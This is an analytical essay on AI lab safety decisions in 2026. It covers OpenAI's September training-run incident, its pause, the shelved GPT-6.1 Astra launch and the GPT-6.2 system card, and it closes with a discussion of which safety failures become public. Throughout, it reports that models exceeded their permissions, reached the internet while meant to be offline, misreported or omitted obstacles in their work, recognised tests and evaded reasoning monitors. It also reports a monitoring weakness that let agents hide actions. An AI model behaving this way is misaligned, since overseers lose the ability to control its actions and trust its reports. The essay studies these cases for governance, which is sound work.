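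A real case soon tested OpenAI's rule for alarms during training. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the internet when it was supposed to be offline. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The alert met OpenAI's 30-minute target, but the run seems to have continued long past the further 30 minutes staff have to rule out a serious alarm. Those 30 minutes may have begun only when someone judged the alert serious, and Mint does not report when that was.

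If the rule did apply from the start, an automated system flagged the problem promptly and people were slow to act. The automatic pause that OpenAI proposed nine days later would address that delay, but it would still depend on software detecting what the agents do. In October, METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, announced that a pilot review had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times.

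After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, six days after the company reported the incident. OpenAI said it used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and that it fixed the flaws they found. A short pause can therefore produce useful evidence, which is a reason to pair a pause with a specific test. However, this evidence comes from OpenAI itself, which also decided when to end the pause.

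### The release OpenAI held back

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. OpenAI's safety team found these problems, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Mint. The model also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. The *Wall Street Journal* did not identify them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

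Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". This sounds more like a judgement than the application of a fixed rule, although "the bar" could mean a score set in advance. Jain named no score and, as Rai reports, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. The new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the danger that it would overstep its instructions.

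OpenAI's 2025 promise that deception could block a launch may have made the judgement easier, because the safety team would not have had to argue that deception was a valid reason to stop. Nobody has said publicly whether the team relied on that promise, who made the final decision, or whether a product manager argued for release.

Of these cases, this one is the clearest sign that executives who are free to release a model will sometimes choose not to, even a day before their annual developer conference. It therefore supports a flexible gate. But OpenAI was under intense scrutiny after the summer's incidents, and Altman had just backed calls for slower development. The company also already had GPT-6 Astra on the market, so holding back an update hurt its business much less than having nothing to sell would have.

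OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, 50 days after announcing it would shelve GPT-6.1. At the time, OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation, and Bloomberg reports that Anthropic's stock market debut was expected days later.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, includes a section on "blocker deception". OpenAI found that the new Astra and a companion model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". GPT-6.1 had fallen short partly because of how it described its work to users, so the released models had at least a closely related weakness. The weakness may have been much milder than in GPT-6.1, or OpenAI may have become more willing to accept it. Outsiders would need comparable scores for GPT-6.1 to know which.

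The card also includes findings that OpenAI might have preferred not to disclose. The new Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading software that monitors its written reasoning. OpenAI also said this was the first model it had released to customers that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz praised the company for admitting this.

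That finding did not require OpenAI to halt if its safeguards were adequate, so the company's candour is consistent with Karnofsky's argument for lighter consequences. OpenAI might also have been candid because the model had passed the threshold too clearly for anyone to deny it.

### The cases outsiders never see

The way each case became public affects what it can teach.

| Case | How the public learned of it | Main source on the internal decision |
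|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India | Press reports | Journalists' sources, partly disputed by OpenAI |
| GPT-4o testing, 2024 | Staff spoke to a newspaper | Anonymous staff, partly disputed by OpenAI |
| Anthropic's shortfalls, 2024 | Anthropic published them | Anthropic |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI released the faulty model | OpenAI |
| Hugging Face attack, 2026 | The victim announced it | OpenAI |
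| Anthropic's test incidents, 2026 | Anthropic disclosed them | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | OpenAI announced its decision | OpenAI |

Concerns that a manager resolves quickly rarely become news, and concerns that nobody raises usually leave nothing to leak. Suppose staff at one company have 100 serious concerns in a year and report 70 of them. Executives resolve 60 and wrongly dismiss 10. Counting the 30 that staff never reported, the company has failed to deal with 40 per cent of the concerns.

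If employees leak 5 of the 10 dismissals, 3 of the 30 unreported concerns lead to visible harm, and the company mentions 1 of the 60 concerns it resolved, the public hears of 9 cases, 8 of which (89 per cent) are failures. If the company publicises 24 resolved concerns instead of 1, the public hears of 32 cases, and 25 per cent are failures. The company then looks considerably better than it is, rather than much worse, although nothing inside it has changed.

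Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. Anthropic's four shortfalls are public because it chose to list them, and a company that breaks its own rules more often but never reviews its compliance might have a cleaner public record. OpenAI appears often in the table partly because its staff have talked to journalists and it has published long accounts of its mistakes. Its products are also widely used, which makes its failures easier to notice.

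The bias is worst when estimating how often people stay silent. Safety staff complained about the GPT-4o schedule, testers voiced doubts about the 2025 update, and the safety team reported the problems with GPT-6.1. This does not mean that people at AI companies usually speak up, because a case in which everyone kept quiet would probably become public only after something went badly wrong, and even then outsiders might never learn that somebody had known.

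These cases also don't show whether a binding gate makes testers more likely to keep concerns to themselves, because none clearly involves a tester who knew that one finding would automatically stop the company's work for months. To learn more, an outside reviewer could choose past launches at random, including uneventful ones, and ask every tester in confidence whether they had withheld a concern. If testers had withheld concerns at 30 per cent of launches and answered honestly, a review of ten launches would have about a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one such launch (1 − 0.7¹⁰).
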